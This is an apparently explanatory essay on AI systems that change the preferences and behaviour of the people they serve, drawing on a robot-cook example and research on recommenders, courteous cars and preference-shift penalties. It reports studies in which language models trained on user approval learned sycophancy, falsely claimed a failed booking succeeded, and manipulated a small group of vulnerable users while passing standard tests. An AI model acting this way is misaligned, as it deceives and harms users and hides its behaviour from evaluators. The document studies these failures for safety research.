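A chat assistant can get approval by being helpful, by telling people what they want to hear or by changing what they want. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to earn a thumbs-up from users played by other language models. After each batch of conversations, they trained the model toward the popular responses and away from the unpopular ones, then repeated the process.

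The model started out largely harmless but learned harmful behavior within a few rounds of training. It learned to agree with users who revealed strong political opinions, however extreme. This is *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear. In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

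In both behaviors, the model wins users' approval without needing to change them, by exploiting their existing opinions or what they can't see. A third setting is closer to the robot that blocks the way to the onions. In it, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the assistant's later responses more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues built the link between going ahead and higher ratings into the simulation, and they describe the setup as unrealistic.

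#### Targeting a few users

In a fourth setting, users talked to the model as if it were a therapist. Williams and colleagues made some users "gameable", meaning they would reward the assistant for encouraging harmful behavior, such as drug use. The others rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encouraged their harmful behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

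The model gained here by telling users apart rather than making them alike. A system with one policy for everyone would have done best by giving everyone sensible advice, because 98 percent of users preferred it. Personalization allowed the model to exploit a small minority.

The researchers first tried adding standard safety examples to the training data. The model did better on safety tests, but the harmful behavior changed little, even when these examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data. They also had another language model remove problematic conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking, which kept those who gave up on the trip from finding out that the booking tool was broken. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

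Common tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change in the model. When only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model's scores were the same as before training. A test that uses typical conversations can easily miss behavior that the model directs at a few people.

The training mostly covered one or two responses at a time. When it was extended to conversations of up to 10 steps, it became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to game simulated approval, but weaker evidence that it would gradually reshape a person to earn more approval later. It did not measure whether users became more predictable.

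### Hidden aims and changing payoffs

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conditions, the model had secret instructions to pursue another aim, such as making the user more dependent on it, collecting their data or promoting a product. In others, the hidden aim was meant to help the user, or there was no hidden aim. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement. Someone who had said they were lonely, for example, rated their agreement that AI can provide emotional support.

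Ratings moved up or down by about 16 points on average, while the median change was close to zero. The researchers then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion. Of the nine scores these produced, only a general rating of persuasiveness was related to how far people's beliefs moved, with a correlation of just 0.14. An auditor who looks only for manipulative language could therefore miss conversations that change people's minds.

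Language models did better when asked to predict the change from the conversation itself, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o's predictions were most accurate, with a correlation of 0.54, for conversations that combined a harmful aim with personal information about the user. This is only weak evidence that open pressure makes people's reactions easier to predict, because accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions for three of the four models.

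Shen and colleagues gave the model its aims through instructions, not by training it on a reward, and measured beliefs right after a single conversation. The experiment tests whether an assistant with such an aim can influence people, but not whether an assistant rewarded for repeat visits would develop that aim or whether people would come to depend on the assistant.

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) studied how payoffs affect manipulation by running six language models through 13,590 scenarios in six tasks. They varied the instructions, the rewards or penalties, and how useful manipulation was for success. In one task, two copies of a model divided 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claimed to value them. The size of the penalty for a false claim had the strongest effect on how often the models lied. In a task where the model was selling a product,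 the most important factor was whether the product was defective, in which case an honest answer would lose the sale.

The researchers label only the penalty in the first task an incentive and call the state of the product "difficulty". By Krueger and colleagues' definition, both are incentives, because both change how much a lie improves the result. But in a game where players contributed to a shared pool, the wording of the instructions had a larger effect than the payoffs.

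A model that manipulated often in one task was not especially likely to do so in another. The average correlation between the models' rankings in different tasks was only 0.055. The absence of manipulation in one setting is therefore poor evidence that an assistant would avoid it when a different reward makes it useful. Zaman and colleagues used other models and scripted buyers as targets, so their results don't show how people respond to manipulation by assistants.

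### Becoming alike without a reward for it

An assistant can make people more alike as a side effect, without being rewarded for it. Suppose a writing assistant suggests the same opening sentence to 100 people and 60 accept it, which makes their texts more similar. If the assistant earns a point for each accepted suggestion, it gets 60 points. It would have earned the same if it had suggested a different opening to each person and 60 had accepted.

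Now suppose people get used to the shared opening, and 80 accept it the following month. An assistant that can offer only one opening gains 20 points because its users have become more alike. If its training connects the first month's suggestions with the second month's points, the assistant has an incentive to make people's writing uniform and can learn to do so.

A controlled experiment comparing texts written with and without help could show that the assistant makes people's writing more alike. It couldn't distinguish between these two cases, because the texts might look the same in both. To tell them apart, researchers would also have to vary the reward. For instance, they could train one assistant on immediate acceptance and another on acceptance over several months, then compare how similar their users' unaided writing becomes.

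Recommendations can also affect individuals and groups in opposite ways. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, ran a field experiment with about 900,000 Spotify users in 17 countries. Some users got podcast recommendations based on the music they listened to, while others got the podcasts most popular with people of similar age and background. The personalized recommendations led people to stream more podcasts, and they narrowed the range each person listened to while widening the range across all users.

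Personalization therefore reduced the variety of podcasts each person played and made listeners differ more from one another. The narrower range probably made each person's next podcast easier to guess for a system that knew their history, although Holtz and colleagues measured diversity, not predictability. The recommendations were meant only to increase listening, so the narrowing they caused is not evidence that the system gained from it.

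## When a more predictable partner is also better off

Becoming more predictable can also be good for the person. If two drivers on a narrow road each chose a side by tossing a coin, they would meet head-on half the time. If everyone drives on the right, nobody has to guess where an oncoming car will be, and most drivers give up nothing they want.

The philosopher David Lewis gave an influential account of such rules in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that Lewis saw a *convention* as a solution to a recurring coordination problem, arbitrary because another rule, such as driving on the left, would also have worked. Everyone follows it, expects the others to, and wants any last holdout to follow it too. In Overcooked's ring of corridors, walking clockwise could be a convention. A robot that always walked clockwise would give its partner a reason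 to do the same, and the two would stop colliding.

People also make themselves predictable without an agent's influence. *How does a partner's motor variability affect joint action?* describes experiments by Vesper and colleagues in which people made the timing of their actions less variable when they had to coordinate it with little information about each other. *Convention for One* (2026) argues that a person can even have conventions with their own past and future selves. A cook who always keeps the knives in the same drawer is easier for a robot to help, but the habit mainly benefits the cook.

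In an example from Wang and colleagues, a volleyball player develops a convention by stepping back so that a teammate takes the ball. Both players gain if they mainly want to win the point, but the player who steps back also decides who does the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of two people who want to have dinner together. One prefers Luigi's and the other Fabio's. Each gets 2 points for meeting at their favorite restaurant, 1 for meeting at the other, and nothing if they miss each other. If they choose independently and at random, with odds that give neither a reason to change, each averages only 2/3 of a point. If the first person always goes to Luigi's, the second does best to follow, so the first gets 2 points and the second gets 1.

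Even the less favored diner gains from this routine, but a coin toss that both can see would give each 1.5 points on average. The restaurant would vary, but anyone who saw the coin could predict where both would go. Traffic lights coordinate drivers in the same way. The two diners' points add up to 3 whether they toss a coin or always go to Luigi's, so an agent that maximizes the total has no reason to prefer the fairer arrangement.

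A collision alarm also changes drivers' behavior in a way they usually welcome. Suppose a driver brakes in time for 60 percent of hazards without the alarm and 95 percent with it. Uncertainty about whether the driver will brake in time falls from 0.97 bits to 0.29, and the driver is safer. Krueger and colleagues count such a shift as desirable because it serves the alarm's purpose. But a system can achieve its designers' goal and still leave people worse off if the goal omits something those people care about.

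### Judging the robot that blocks the onions

It is harder to judge whether the cook benefits when the robot blocks the way to the onions so that the cook fetches tomatoes, which are worth twice as much. The answer depends on what the score counts, how easily the cook can still choose onions, whether the cook's varied choices were useful, and whether the cook would approve.

An onion soup earns 20 points and a tomato soup 40, so each switch from onion to tomato adds 20 points. Suppose the tomatoes are farther away, and the cook would give up 5 points to avoid the extra walk and 10 points for the enjoyment of making onion soup. The switch then leaves the cook 5 points better off. If the enjoyment were worth 20 points, the switch would leave the cook 5 points worse off, but the recorded score would still rise by 20.

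Hong and colleagues call this kind of influence a "double-edged sword". An agent can coach people who lack information it has, but one with the wrong objective, or a wrong picture of the situation, can make them do worse. Players in their game presumably cared little about the onions themselves, so the score left out less of what mattered to them than it would in a real kitchen.

#### What partners value besides the score

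Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Collaboration* that people often don't prefer the partner that earns the most points. In their experiment, 287 people each played a game with two of five AI agents. The person and the agent intercepted moving targets, each worth up to 15 points, and tried to get the highest team score. They played under two conditions, with at most 5 or at most 15 targets on the screen. After trying both agents under each condition, people chose the one they preferred.

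| What the agent did | Share of pairings in which people chose it, few targets | Share, many targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the person's plans | 20% | 23% |
| Left alone the targets the person was about to reach | 65% | 62% |
| Did this and stayed in the other half of the arena | 49% | 68% |
| Left the person's targets alone and paused about as long as the person did between moves | 50% | 54% |
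| Left the person's targets alone and went for the least valuable of the others | 67% | 44% |

With few targets, the agent that ignored people's plans produced the highest team score but was the least popular. Teams with the agent that left people's targets alone scored almost as high. With many targets, they scored slightly higher than teams with the agent that ignored plans, though the difference was not significant. Leaving people's targets alone therefore reduced the team score only a little, if at all.

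People preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. Neither their own score nor the agent's had a clear effect on which agent they chose. When there were few targets, people also disliked agents that took targets they were already pursuing. Mayer and colleagues conclude that people want to make a meaningful contribution to the team.

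Participants received $5 regardless of how many points they earned, so preferring a lower-scoring partner didn't reduce their pay. The experiment didn't measure how much money or safety people would give up for a more considerate agent. It is still good evidence that a team score can omit something partners care about. For example, a robot could earn the most points even if cooks ranked it last as a partner because it kept getting in their way.

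Some of the predictability can also come from the agent. All five agents switched plans only if the new plan was expected to earn at least 20 percent more points. In pilot tests, people found agents with a lower threshold too erratic. The higher threshold made it easier for people to plan around the agent without changing what they wanted to do.

#### Freedom to choose differently

A blocked cook can still get onions by waiting or going around the robot. We could measure the restriction by comparing how long the cook takes to fetch onions with and without the robot there. Even when the robot has gone back to its own work and the cook looks free, the robot would probably get in the way again if the cook turned back toward the onions.

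Ease of deviation can't be the only criterion, because even a useful convention can be dangerous to break, as when someone drives on the wrong side of the road. That danger comes from the need to coordinate with other drivers, whereas the robot alone causes the delay in the kitchen. Lewis also expected people to reproach or distrust anyone who broke a useful convention, which would make even a harmless rule harder to abandon.

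#### Variation that carries information

If tomato soup is always worth double, a cook only loses points by making onion soup. Suppose instead that only the cook sees the orders, as in the earlier soup example, that 20 percent of customers want onion soup, and that the wrong soup earns nothing. A cook who always makes onion soup averages 4 points per soup, one who always makes tomato soup averages 32, and one who follows the orders averages 36. Steering the cook who always makes onion soup to tomato soup therefore adds 28 points per soup, but steering the cook who follows orders loses 4.

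So the robot needs to know why the cook wants onions before blocking the cook's way. The volleyball convention has a similar limit, because a player who steps back from every ball will lose the ones that only they could have reached. A better convention would depend on where the ball lands, so that each player's behavior would still vary but the other could predict it.

#### Approval of the change

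If someone told the cook that tomatoes were worth double, the cook would probably switch without being blocked. This suggests that the robot is correcting a mistake rather than overriding what the cook wants. The cook might still object to being blocked, with good reason if the robot could have told them about the bonus instead.

Approval is harder to use as a test if the robot also changes the cook's tastes. After a month of making tomato soup, a cook who used to love onion soup may prefer tomato and be glad of the change, even though the same cook might have hated the idea at the start. If we ask only afterward whether the cook approves, the answer will partly reflect the robot's influence.

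### Whose preferences should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* sets out this problem formally. An ordinary Markov decision process has one fixed reward function. The paper replaces it with a family of reward functions R_θ, one for each cognitive state θ the person might be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges the agent's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change this state as well as the outside world, with probability

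T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. The two versions of Bob judge these actions differently:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

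No policy is best according to both versions, which the researchers call *normative ambiguity*. Suppose the system maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30 points. Showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because he dislikes the first one and then wants more. The system therefore converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

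The researchers prove a more general result for a person with two possible states and a change that can't be undone. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could before, changing the person is optimal over a long enough horizon.

#### The same numbers with a different story

The researchers then use the same numbers for a second example, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. Diana doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but once energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. No rule that uses only the states, actions and ratings can do both, because these are identical in the two cases.

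One could object that the model is incomplete and should include whatever makes Bob's case different. The researchers agree that this would help, but doubt that designers could identify and measure everything relevant for a system that operates in many situations. They also note that nudging Diana against her wishes could be paternalistic, so even the intuition about her case is disputable.

#### Eight candidate objectives

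The paper compares eight ways of deciding which ratings a system should maximize.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they give higher ratings later |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Can reward changing people even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can keep people from changing their minds, or push them into a life they come to hate |
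| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for improving on how the person would have developed, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must leave their development unchanged | Often allows only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, one step at a time | Still allows influence that pays immediately, such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
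| Privileged reward | Those of one state that someone has judged correct | Someone has to choose that state, and the system may still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | Often allows only doing nothing |

Recommenders that maximize clicks over time come close to maximizing real-time reward. A chat assistant trained on people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to maximizing final reward, because the answer can influence the person before they rate it.

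A system that maximizes only a person's initial ratings can still have a reason to change them. In the paper's example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. A system that maximizes Derek's initial ratings pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, because the original Derek would have approved. Using the preferences he would have had without the system leads to the same result, since he would have kept his ambition.

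Such natural baselines are still appealing because they allow for some change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) suggests that preference shifts could count as "safe" if they would happen without the system's interference.

ParetoUD, the most cautious proposal that still allows some influence, requires a policy π to satisfy

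EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the total reward that the person would expect from the policy if they judged all of it from state θ. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that no other passing policy beats, meaning that none is better by one state's standard and at least as good by all the others. This allows influence that every version of the person would consider an improvement. But natural Bob objects to any conspiracy theories and tired Diana to any nudges, so the system can only do nothing in either case.

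These examples prove that each objective can fail, but not that it would fail in every application. They also assume that the designers know all the reward functions and how people move between them, which makes the problem easier than it would be in practice. The researchers don't expect to find a perfect objective, but they point out that people help each other acceptably without one, and hope that AI systems can too.

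Whether the cook is better off depends largely on whether the robot changes the cook's beliefs or tastes. A cook who doesn't know about the bonus will see the blocking as a nuisance, while one who knows may approve of it. The paper suggests that a system could use the ratings people would give if their beliefs were correct. Those ratings would be enough to judge the blocking if the cook cared only about points both before and after the robot's influence, but not if the original cook knew about the bonus and still wanted to make onion soup.

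### Preferences about preferences

People don't always want their existing tastes protected. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that a remedy for preference manipulation must take account of *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes to like them, so as not to miss out on a whole cuisine. This researcher would welcome a recommender that gradually gave them a taste for mushrooms, whereas one that treated the dislike as fixed could prevent that change.

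A guilty pleasure is the opposite case, in which someone enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. Their clicks show what they enjoy but not what they would like to enjoy. Ashton and Franklin therefore argue that one can't tell whether a change was welcome by analyzing what caused it. The system also has to learn what people think of the change.

This could help distinguish Bob from Diana. Natural Bob presumably doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist, while tired Diana may wish she felt like exercising. The formal model can't directly represent this difference because its reward functions rate the system's actions but not changes from one set of preferences to another. The researchers list this as a limitation and suggest adding ratings for such changes.

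People also have preferences about how they change. Ashton and Franklin contrast self-development, which people usually choose, with manipulation by someone else, which they do not permit. They add that a person can be manipulated even while knowing about it and understanding how it works. A cook might be happy to learn to like tomato soup through tastings, but not because a robot stood in front of the onions every day.

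Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change someone and ask for consent before showing it. Film classifications already give viewers a similar warning about content. The system could also tell people which tastes it has inferred. A user could then correct a supposed taste for 1970s musicals, and the system would treat the choices that led to that inference as an anomaly.

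The proposal makes manipulation harder, but Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system could also try to change people's meta-preferences. They cite work suggesting that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, which may make this difficult, but they leave open how difficult. They did not test the proposal on users.

Asking in advance can also create a conflict later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. In her first instruction, she explicitly stated which of her future preferences should count, but if the assistant follows that instruction, it overrules what she wants now.

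## Measuring induced change against a natural baseline and penalizing it

Designers need to know how much of a change the agent caused, whether or not the change is welcome. Comparing a person's behavior before and after isn't enough, because people also change on their own. Suppose a cook made dish B 60 percent of the time before the robot arrived and makes it 80 percent of the time a month later. If similar cooks without a robot went from 60 to 75 percent over the same month, the robot probably caused only 5 of the 20 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison can also miss influence. If the cook stays at 60 percent while the other cooks drop to 40, the robot may have kept the cook from changing.

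The other cooks supply a *natural baseline*, an estimate of how a person would have behaved or changed without the agent's influence. The *induced shift* is the difference between that baseline and how the person changes with the agent.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review research on how preferences change. People's priorities shift with age, hunger affects how patient they are, and choosing something can make them value it more, especially if they had no strong preference before. A cook who has to pick a dish every day might therefore settle on a favorite without a robot's influence.

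People also influence each other. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates users whose opinions respond both to a platform's recommendations and to other users. Its baseline is a population that never clicks on a recommendation. When users click less as their opinions drift, their opinions end up close to those of the baseline population, so most of the remaining drift comes from other people. Someone who only compared users' opinions before and after would attribute all of that drift to the platform.

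What people watch may also change even if their tastes have not, because the recommender has updated its estimate of their preferences and shows them different content. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) examines recommendations after a campaign on a content platform. The share of celebrity content rose by 1.13 and 1.71 percent in the two groups that had previously seen a moderate amount of it, but hardly changed in the group that had seen the most. The researchers think the recommender had learned from people's responses to the campaign.

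### Choosing what to compare with

Researchers have used four main kinds of baseline, each with its own weakness.

| Baseline | In the kitchen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person's starting state | The cook on the day the robot arrived | Counts changes the robot didn't cause |
| No agent | The same cook without a robot | Nobody can observe it for a cook who has one |
| A random agent | The cook with a robot that acts at random | Random behavior also influences people |
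| An agent that continues as before | The cook if the robot kept doing what it was doing | Treats the robot's existing influence as normal |

Research on *side effects* had already examined this choice for agents that disturb objects, such as a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a reward of

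r − β d(s; s′),

where r is the task reward, s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are and β sets the weight of the penalty. A robot that has to make an omelette should still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. It should walk around the vase, because the shortcut gains it very little.

"Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability" tests several baselines in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person, and the agent only has to reach a goal square. When the baseline is the starting state, the agent loses points if the person eats the sushi, because the world can't return to that state. Under two of the three distance measures, the agent learned to take the sushi off the belt. Using the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing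 as the baseline solved this problem, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway.

Using inaction as the baseline caused a problem in a second world, where the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. Several versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

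One remedy for interference and offsetting is to compare the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each action then incurs its penalty once, when the agent takes it. To include delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt, the comparison also covers how both versions of the world would develop if the agent did nothing from then on. Agents using this baseline avoided both problems.

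Similar failures could arise with people. If the baseline is the cook's original habits, a robot would again have a reason to interfere when a friend teaches the cook a new recipe. If the baseline is instead a kitchen that never had a robot, the robot keeps losing points after it teaches the cook a faster way to chop onions. Once it has collected the reward for faster work, it may gain by getting the cook to forget the technique.

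The choice of distance measure also matters. One measure that Krakovna and colleagues tested reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases incurs the same penalty as breaking one. Under this measure, a robot that had permanently changed one of a cook's habits would have no reason to avoid changing the others.

### A penalty for shifting the cook's choices

Suppose a cook's soups are 40 percent tomato, 40 percent onion and 20 percent mushroom when the robot arrives. Tomatoes then come into season, and similar cooks without robots shift to 50, 30 and 20 percent, while the cook with the robot shifts to 70, 20 and 10 percent. A simple measure of the shift is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the share of soups that would have to change to turn one set of proportions into the other. The cook's total change from the starting proportions is 30 percent,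 but the induced shift, measured against the cooks without robots, is ½(20 + 10 + 10) = 20 percent.

The robot earns 9 points per soup if it steers the cook toward tomato soup and 7 if it leaves the cook alone. It could also hide the extra tomatoes so that the cook keeps the old proportions, which earns 6.5. The designers subtract 12 times the shift, written as a fraction, from the robot's reward.

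| What the robot does | Tomato, onion, mushroom | Points before penalty | Points with the cook's old habits as baseline | Points with similar cooks as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers toward tomato | 70, 20, 10 | 9 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Leaves the cook alone | 50, 30, 20 | 7 | 5.8 | 7 |
| Hides the extra tomatoes | 40, 40, 20 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

With the cook's old habits as the baseline, the robot does best by hiding the tomatoes, just as the other agent removed the sushi. It does best by leaving the cook alone if the baseline is similar cooks and the penalty is weighted heavily enough. Steering adds 2 points and shifts a fifth of the soups, so the robot would still steer at any weight below 10.

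The penalty applies to any shift, whether or not it makes the cook more predictable. We can measure predictability by the entropy of the cook's choices, which was 1.52 bits at the start, is 1.16 bits now, and would have been about 1.49 bits without the robot. The season explains a third of the shift in proportions but only about a tenth of the fall in entropy. However, a penalty on lost entropy alone would let the robot turn a cook who makes 70 percent tomato soup into one who makes 70 percent onion soup.

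Chance can also look like influence. If a cook chooses between two soups by tossing a coin, the share of each soup will differ by about 6 percentage points on average between two batches of 100. With a penalty weight of 12, the robot would lose almost 0.7 points per soup even though the cook's behavior hadn't changed.

### Predicting shifts before deployment

A company with millions of users can't wait a month to see how a new recommender changes them. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose estimating the shift before deployment, using records of how people responded to earlier systems.

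The records contain each *slate*, or list of items that the system showed, and the item the user picked. A neural network reads this history and estimates the user's current preferences. An assumed formula, the *choice model*, then turns these preferences into a probability for each possible pick:

P(x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β x·u).

Here u is the user's preference and x is an item, both represented as arrows of length 1. The product x·u is the engagement the user gets from the item, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A higher β means the user's picks follow their preferences more closely. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded picks likely, and it doesn't require data on what people's preferences were.

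To test a new recommender, the researchers let it choose a slate for a simulated user. They then draw the user's pick from the model's probabilities, add the slate and the pick to the user's history, and repeat. They average many such runs to forecast how preferences would move under a recommender that has never been used with real people.

The old recommender may already have changed existing users, so the researchers train another network to infer a user's initial preferences from their later picks. A third network then estimates how those preferences would have developed if a different recommender had served the user from the start.

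#### Safe shifts

The forecasts show how people would change, but not which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues call a few kinds of change *safe shifts* and treat large departures from them as suspect. The simplest is no change from the initial preferences. Another, which they call *natural preference shifts*, is how preferences would develop if the recommender showed items at random. They chose it because a random recommender has no goal to steer people toward.

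The distance between a user's actual preferences u and the safe ones is

D = Σ E[x·u − x·u_safe],

where the sum runs over the items the user picks. This is how much more the actual user values those items than a version of the user with safe preferences would. If a recommender has turned someone's preferences by 90 degrees and they pick items that match their new taste exactly, each pick adds 1 to the distance.

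The training objective subtracts both distances from engagement, with weights ν₁ for initial preferences and ν₂ for natural shifts. Collecting the terms gives

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) x·u + ν₁ x·u₀ + ν₂ x·u_nat,

where u₀ is the user's initial preference and u_nat is the preference they would have developed under the random recommender. If both weights are one third, all three terms count equally, as they did in the experiments. The recommender then tries to find items that would suit the user as they are now, as they were at first, and as they would have become with random recommendations.

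### A simulation in which predictable users pay more

Testing the method requires knowing people's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues used simulated users. Each preference and each item is a direction on a circle, with equally many items in every direction. The users' preferences start around 130 degrees.

The researchers deliberately gave the recommender an incentive to make people predictable. They varied β around the circle, with a lower peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a higher peak of 4 at 270 degrees. If users see items from all directions equally often, the choice formula gives an average engagement per pick of about 0.45 for a user at 80 degrees and about 0.86 for one at 270. Both users have the same selection of items, so the difference comes only from how randomly they choose.

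The recommender can change simulated users' preferences because the users adapt to what they expect to see. They expect future slates to favor the most common kinds of items in the current one, and they tend to adopt preferences that would make those slates more satisfying. The expected share of each kind of item is proportional to the cube of its current share, so a slate with 60 percent sports and 40 percent politics would lead a user to expect about 77 percent sports.

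With random recommendations, preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted toward the weaker peak at 80 degrees. A recommender that planned for long-term engagement drove preferences to the opposite peak, where people's choices were least random. A myopic recommender pushed preferences the same way, but less strongly.

The table shows average scores over 1,000 simulated histories for recommenders trained and evaluated with the true rules for how users change.

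| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement, but its items had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. If a user's preferences move from 130 to 270 degrees, an item that perfectly matches the new preferences has a value of 1, but under the original preferences its value would have been about −0.77.

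The penalty fixed most of this, but it also lowered long-horizon engagement by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight reduction, though a company might find it hard to accept. The penalized system was bound to do well on the total, which it was trained to maximize, so the size of the engagement loss is the more useful finding.

The items users picked were worth 6.21 by their initial preferences but only 5.28 by their current ones, so the system served their old tastes better than their present ones. The distance D doesn't discourage this, because it becomes negative in such cases.

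#### Results with learned user models

A real company wouldn't know the true rules for how its users change, so the researchers repeated the test with user models learned from 7,500 simulated histories of 10 picks each. The next table compares the long-horizon recommenders' true totals with a learned model's estimates.

| How the recommender learned | Penalty | True total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
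| With the true users | No | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| With the true users | Yes | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| With the learned model | No | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| With the learned model | Yes | 15.52 | 15.15 |

Training on the learned model worked almost as well as training on the true users, as long as the recommender was penalized. Every penalized recommender also scored higher than every unpenalized one on both the true and the estimated totals, so the estimates were accurate enough to distinguish penalized recommenders from unpenalized ones.

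The estimates were too favorable to the systems that most needed scrutiny. For the unpenalized recommender trained on the learned model, the estimated total was more than twice the true one. Its true score was −1.83 by the preferences people would have had with random recommendations, but the estimate was +1.48. Someone auditing that system without comparing it to others could have concluded that it was harmless.

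### Courteous cars

Cars that plan around other drivers need a baseline for a different reason. A driver who brakes for a merging car loses some time, but driving always takes time and effort, and the car shouldn't have to answer for all of it. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, penalize only the inconvenience that the car adds. The car minimizes

C_self + λ max(0, C_H − C_alt),

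where C_self is the car's own cost, covering safety, speed and comfort, C_H is the driver's cost given what the car does, and C_alt is the lowest cost the driver could have had in an alternative situation. The weight λ sets how courteous the car is.

The car gets no bonus for making the driver better off than in the alternative scenario, so it can't make up for cutting the driver off by helping them later. Sun and colleagues justify leaving out the bonus with research showing that people care more about losses than about equal gains.

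The baseline could be what the driver would do if the car were absent, if it did whatever helped the driver most, or if it kept doing what it was doing. In many situations, all three baselines are the same. For example, if a driver is going straight and the car is about to merge in front, the driver would have continued undisturbed in all three cases.

The answers differ when the driver wants to turn right onto a road where the car is approaching. Suppose the driver loses 2 points by turning at once and 5 by waiting. If the alternative is an absent or helpful car, the car adds 3 points of inconvenience by going first. If the alternative is a car that keeps its speed, going first adds none, because the driver would have had to wait anyway. In the simulations, the car yielded under the first two definitions and went first under the third.

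A higher λ generally made the simulated cars more considerate. They left larger gaps when merging, merged behind a faster driver instead of in front, and waited for oncoming traffic before turning left. In one case, a car with a very high λ backed up to block a third vehicle so that the driver could pass undisturbed. Its formula counted only the driver's inconvenience, so inconveniencing the third vehicle added no penalty.

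Sun and colleagues then checked whether people drive this way. They took 153 real lane changes on a California highway, used 100 to learn what drivers seemed to be minimizing, and used the result to reproduce the other 53. Including the courtesy term brought the reproduced paths closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. This is evidence that people take each other's inconvenience into account, but it doesn't show whether drivers would prefer a courteous car or how courteous it should be.

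The courtesy term measures how much a driver loses, while the method of Carroll and colleagues measures how much a person changes. A car that gradually taught drivers to yield without inconveniencing them would incur no courtesy penalty, however predictable they became. A single abrupt merge could annoy a driver without changing their habits. The courtesy term also assumes that the driver's preferences are known and fixed.

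### What would have happened without the agent?

A random recommender is a poor substitute for no recommender, because it shows people many things they would never have looked for and may convince them that there is nothing good to watch. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would have compared their users with people who could see all available content and choose freely how their preferences develop, but nobody can collect data from such people.

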